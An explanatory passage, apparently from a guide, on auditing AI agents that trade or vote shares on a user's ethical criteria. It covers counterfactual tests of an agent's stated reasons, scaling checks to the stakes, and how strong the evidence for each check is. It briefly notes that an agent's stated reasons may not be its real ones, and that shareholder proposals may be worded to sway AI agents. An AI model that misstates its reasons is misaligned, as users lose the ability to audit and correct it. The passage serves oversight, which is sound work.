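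A user can test a stated reason by changing one fact and running the decision again without making a real trade. Suppose the agent says it sold the hotel chain because of two court rulings on unpaid wages. If it still sells after the user removes the rulings from the evidence, either they were not the reason or another reason was enough. Changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the companies, should make no difference. Shimizu and colleagues built their experiment on single changes of this kind and found that missing evidence held some models back far more than a poor match with the shopper's taste.

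Such a test shows how the agent behaves now, which may differ from how it behaved when it made the trade, especially if the developer has since replaced the model. Running each version of the test several times helps separate the effect of the change from random variation. Testing the agent's reasoning cannot reveal that a company lied about its injury figures. To discover that, the user would need evidence from outside the agent's sources.

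### Matching the effort to the stakes

These checks don't take long. The elicitation experiment lasted five minutes, and the one on moral dilemmas took about 14. If an investor spent 20 minutes on similar questions and the agent then made 200 purchases under the resulting criteria, the investor's time would average six seconds per purchase.

For groceries, a few firm exclusions, a spending limit and an occasional look at past purchases are probably enough, because a mistake does little harm and the user can correct it the next week. For retirement savings, written criteria, a review of disputed companies and a check by a second model are worthwhile, because a misreading could affect a large sum for decades. Share votes are worth confirming when the outcome may be close or the proposal is contentious, because a shareholder can't change a vote after the meeting and someone may have worded the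 proposal to sway AI agents.

The evidence for these checks is uneven. The table shows the closest test of each one among the studies above.

| Check | Real users? | Ethical preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Yes, with summaries of tastes and values | Partly, in moral dilemmas |
| Rival readings of an instruction | No | No |
| Questions and feedback | Yes | Yes, in moral dilemmas and the bread task |
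| Revising criteria while grading | Yes, nine professionals | No |
| Disagreement between models | No | Value conflicts, but no user's own preferences |
| Rules for asking and confirming | Yes, in a simulated day and with people playing shoppers | No |
| Auditing decisions and reasons | No | No |

Even the tests on ethical preferences asked people to judge short descriptions of dilemmas, which is easier than judging companies from incomplete reports. Results from simulated users may also not carry over to ethical questions. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with users simulated by GPT-4, the simulation worked well for article recommendations and email addresses, but not for the question of when it is acceptable to steal bread.
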